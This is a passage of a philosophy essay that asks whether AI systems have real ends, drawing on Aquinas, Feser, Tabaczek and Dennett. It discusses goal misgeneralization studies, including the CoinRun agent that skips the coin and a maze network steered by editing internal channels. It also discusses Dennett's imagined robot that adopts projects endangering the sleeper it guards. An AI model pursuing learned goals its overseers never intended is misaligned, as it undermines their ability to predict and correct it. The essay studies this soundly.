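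In his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, Aquinas explains Aristotle's reply to people who think nature cannot act for ends because it does not deliberate. Skilled craftsmen do not deliberate either. A practiced writer does not stop to consider how to form each letter, and a harpist who deliberated over every chord would look like a beginner. Nature seems to differ from art only because nature works from within. Aquinas concludes that nature is a kind of divine art impressed on things, by which they move toward their ends, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to form themselves into a ship.

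Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, describes Aquinas as balancing two principles that seem opposed. Natures work toward their ends through internal principles, but things without knowledge need direction from outside. Aquinas reconciles the two by placing the first within the second.

Engineers now come closer to the imagined shipbuilder than Aquinas could have expected. They can design short strands of DNA that fold a longer strand into a chosen shape when someone mixes them together and cools the mixture. A more familiar example is the guided missile, which can sense its target and steer after launch, unlike an archer's arrow.

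Aquinas's discussion also suggests how a Thomist could resist the comparison with the missile. Just before the passage about the timbers, he returns to Aristotle's example of a doctor who treats himself, where the medical skill is in the patient only by coincidence. The missile's guidance system is likewise inside a metal body, but the ability to steer does not come from the nature of metal. The folded DNA is a harder case. A Thomist might say that the strands have become a new molecule with its own nature, as Styrofoam has, and that only the picture people see in its shape is imposed.

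Marie George, a Thomist who disagrees with Feser about divine design, is more willing than he is to say that machines act for ends. In *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley's Argument from Design*, George examines the Fifth Way, Aquinas's argument from the regular behavior of natural things to an intelligent God. The argument's first premise is that whatever regularly works in the same way to bring about the best result acts for an end. George points out that this applies to washing machines as much as to natural bodies. On this reading, a washing machine really does work toward clean clothes, even though that end comes from the people who built it.

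### Whether God is an artificer

Feser nevertheless objects to calling God an artificer. He says, in his 2016 paper that Gaine quotes, that natural objects are not a kind of artifact, so God is not related to them as an artificer. His main targets are William Paley, who compared organisms with watches in 1802, and the intelligent design movement, which argues that some features of living things are evidence of a designer.

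William Dembski, a leading theorist of intelligent design, says that the art of building life is not in the matter that makes up living things, just as the art of shipbuilding is not in the wood. Feser (2010), in *Intelligent design theory and mechanism*, replies that this makes God's creation of a living thing look like the rearrangement of materials that have no tendency to live. Feser says that a living thing would have its functions even if God had not created it, though he holds that this is impossible.

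In *Reply to Torley and Cudworth*, Feser (2011) says he has never denied that God designed the world. He objects to the idea that God first made a complete material object and then gave it a function. People make a paperweight this way, by taking a stone that already exists and putting it on a pile of papers. But he argues that nothing could have all of a snake's material and behavioral properties and still lack its ends. If God turned a stone into an oak, he would replace the underlying matter's substantial form with a new one, rather than cleverly fit bits of stone together.

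Gaine thinks Feser can say all this and still call God an artificer, because divine art, unlike human art, gives things substantial forms and intrinsic ends. He quotes Aquinas as saying that natural things are "in a certain way the artefacts of God himself".

The disagreement between Gaine and Feser is fairly small. Gaine asks Feser to "modify or rather clarify" his conclusion, and both believe that a mind designed the vine and that the vine's ends are still its own. They differ over whether "artificer" is a misleading word for such a designer.

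Feser's description of work in two stages fits some AI systems well. Operators install the chips first and load a model's weights later, so the hardware is complete before it has the function of answering questions. His remark about the snake poses a difficulty for him, because nothing could have all the material and behavioral properties of a running chess machine and still lack a tendency toward winning positions. Feser could answer that this tendency is only behavior and does not make winning the machine's purpose, but a philosopher who rejects natural ends could say the same about the snake.

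In the 2011 post, Feser also argues that people can change a natural thing without making it an artifact. Vincent Torley had suggested that corn is an artifact, because people bred it from a wild grass called teosinte, and that it nonetheless has built-in ends. Feser answers that the breeders only drew out tendencies the grass already had. In his view, something is an artifact only if its parts have no built-in tendency to function together as a whole.

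A corn breeder starts with a plant that already grows and reproduces by nature, whereas an untrained neural network is a set of random numbers stored on chips, with no tendency toward chess or conversation for training to draw out. Training does resemble breeding in that engineers do not write the abilities that result. The difference in starting points supports Feser, although it would not persuade someone who thinks that a thing can acquire new ends without having had any before.

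### Tabaczek on goals that come from a program

Tabaczek uses a term from biology, "teleonomy", for the goal-directedness of AI systems. Colin Pittendrigh coined the word, and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defined it as goal-directedness that a process or behavior owes to "the operation of a program". Tabaczek says that in AI the program comes from outside, and that this makes an AI's goals qualitatively different from the ends of natural things.

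Mayr was writing about organisms, however. In another passage that Tabaczek quotes, Mayr says that behavior based on an individual's genetic code is no more and no less purposive than the actions of a suitably programmed computer. By Mayr's definition, a swallow building a nest and a robot returning to its charger are both teleonomic. To distinguish them, Tabaczek must add the condition that someone imposed the program, which the comparison with Mayr does not support.

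In a footnote, Tabaczek gives two answers about emergent goals. He says that they derive from engineers' ends, and that they belong to mere artifacts and "sophisticated aggregates of parts". His example of a new disposition, earlier in the paper, is a text-editing system that corrects words from a general dictionary and then, without further instructions, begins to look for words the dictionary leaves out.

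The first answer suits the text editor, because looking for missing words serves the purpose its makers had in mind. It is too strong as a general principle, since Aquinas holds that all natural ends derive from God and are still intrinsic. The second answer avoids this problem because it depends on what the system is. But it combines artifacts and aggregates, which Feser keeps separate. For him, an artifact has an imposed end and an aggregate has none, so if AI systems were aggregates in his sense, their emergent goals would not be derived from anyone. Tabaczek seems to mean only that the parts of the system do not form a single substance.

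Tabaczek also concedes that if an appetite is just a thing's inclination toward what accords with its nature, one could attribute appetites to inanimate objects, including AI. This fits poorly with the answers above. A Thomist who thinks an AI system has no nature of its own would have to say that the inclinations belong to its materials.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Goals that nobody intended are the hardest for this part of the argument to explain. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen and runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin.

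In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues used the game to study what a trained agent had learned. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to make rewarded behavior more likely. The game rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. The computer generated many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the far right end.

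The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the monsters and jumped the gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It kept its skill but used it for something other than what its designers wanted. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent made this mistake less often.

During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" led to the same behavior, much as addition and quaddition give the same answers when both numbers are below 57. In Kripke's case, asking the designer tells us which function a calculator is supposed to compute. Here the designers could have said that the agent was supposed to get the coin, which was the end they had imposed on it, but anyone who relied on their answer would have predicted its behavior wrongly, because its physical tendency was to go to the end of the level.

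The designers did not want the agent to reach the end of the level, and the people who ran the test did not use it for that purpose. The tangle of dead vines is not a dam because nobody put it there to hold back water, and for the same reason, the agent is not for running to the end. By Feser's definitions, reaching the end can only be an apparent goal, like the water's apparent goal of reaching the bottom of the hill.

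He could soften this by saying that the agent has a real but borrowed end, getting the coin, and is bad at achieving it. That explains why running past the coin counts as a failure, but not why the agent is so good at getting past obstacles to somewhere else. A badly tied hammock that drops Tarzan on the ground shows no comparable skill.

Another possibility is that an end can be imposed without anyone intending it. Derived meaning need not match what the person who produced it intended. A tourist who means to order soup but copies the wrong line from a phrasebook can hand a waiter a note that asks for a dentist, because the conventions of the language fix what the note says. If ends worked the same way, training might impose a goal that no trainer had in mind, which is roughly what Tabaczek's answer requires. But linguistic conventions depend on a community of speakers who intend to use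 words in certain ways, and no community has a convention by which rewarding a program for reaching coins makes reaching the end of the level its purpose.

Feser can therefore consistently call the goal merely apparent, and he probably has to. The researchers' definition of their subject gives him some support. They asked whether the agent's behavior is better explained by treating it as something that pursues a reward or as a device that maps inputs to outputs. A description can be the best way to predict a thing without identifying an end the thing really has.

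The drawback is that "apparent" now covers very different cases. Water running downhill does not climb over a ridge to reach a lower valley, and if the water behind the dead vines finds a way around them, the vines do not move to block it. The agent, however, adjusts its jumps to each new level and keeps heading for the same place.

A later experiment makes it harder to argue that the goal exists only in the minds of observers. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had learned to steer a simulated mouse through mazes toward cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that tracked the cheese's location. By changing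 even a single value in one of these channels, they could often draw the mouse to a place without cheese.

This shows that the pursuit of cheese depends on particular structures in the network and is not just a convenient description. Feser can accept that, since a thermostat also has a part that sets the temperature it maintains, and he would not say that the thermostat wants the room to be warm. But he can no longer compare the goal with the meaning of dark clouds, because that meaning exists only in people who make an inference. He needs to say that the tendency is real but is not an end.

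The last step of the Thomist argument, that a machine's only genuine ends come from its makers and users, is true by Feser's definitions, but only because they exclude anything else from being a genuine end. We still cannot find out what a trained system will work toward by asking what its makers or users want.

### Dennett's robot and the sleeper

Dennett tells a story about a machine that would have to develop goals of its own. Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only in a hibernation capsule. No organization can be trusted to look after the capsule for four hundred years, so the sleeper needs a machine to do it. The safer plan is to put the capsule inside a large robot that can move around, find energy and avoid threats, because a fixed site, even one with a good supply of energy, might become dangerous.

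The sleeper will not be awake to give instructions, and nobody can foresee everything the robot will meet, so it will have to work out its own plans. Other people may have built robots for the same purpose, and this one will need to judge when to compete with them and when to cooperate. Over the centuries it may adopt projects that its designer never imagined, some of which may even put the sleeper at risk.

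Dennett expects philosophers such as Searle to say that the robot's goals are not really its own, because they all derive from the sleeper's wish to survive. He argues that if the robot's goals are derived for this reason, human goals are derived too. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes people as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection built human bodies because they helped genes to survive, and human purposes developed as ways of helping them survive. Dennett accepts that human purposes are real, but he thinks they are real in the same way as the robot's.

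Many philosophers dismissed the idea. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, says their dismissal dumbfounded him because the biology behind the idea was not even controversial. The biology supports the claim that natural selection shaped human bodies, but it does not show that human purposes are borrowed in Searle and Feser's sense. The robot's purpose is borrowed from the sleeper, who wants to survive, whereas genes and natural selection have no wants from which human purposes could be borrowed.

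By Feser's definitions, Dennett's account would make human purposes merely apparent rather than derived, since they would be neither intrinsic nor imposed by a mind. Dennett accepts something close to this. He does not believe that thoughts have an original kind of intentionality that machines lack, and he treats attributing purposes at every level as a matter of interpretation.

Dennett also sees that the same reasoning applies to the functions of bodily organs. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs by. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that no physical fact about the speaker determines which. As Feser reports, Dennett concludes that there is likewise no objective fact about whether the function of the heart is to pump blood.

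Feser gives Dennett the same answer about meaning that he gives Kripke's skeptic. He argues that denying determinate thought is incoherent and that thought is therefore not physical. Similarly, he says of the heart that biologists cannot do without functions, and that if naturalism leaves no room for them, this is a reason to reject naturalism.

The reply about thought is stronger. If all purpose and meaning were only interpretation, somebody would still have to do the interpreting, and an interpretation is itself about something. Dennett would have to explain what makes it about something by appealing to a further interpretation, and it is hard to see where the explanation could stop. The reply about the heart is easier to resist, because a biologist can explain how hearts helped animals survive without saying that hearts are for anything in Aristotle's sense.

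Neither reply shows that the robot's goals are borrowed. Suppose the sleeper dies in the fiftieth year and the robot, unable to detect this, guards the capsule for another three centuries. Nobody wants it to anymore, unless the sleeper's old wish still counts. Feser says that Tarzan's abandoned hammock stops being a hammock, but in his example the vines have also died and come untied. He does not say whether an artifact keeps its end if it still works after everyone who had a use for it is gone.

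On both Feser's view and Dennett's, human purposes have a source outside human beings. For Dennett that source is a mindless process, while for Feser it is God, who gives things their ends by giving them substantial forms. Feser therefore cannot dismiss the robot's goals merely because they came from somebody else.
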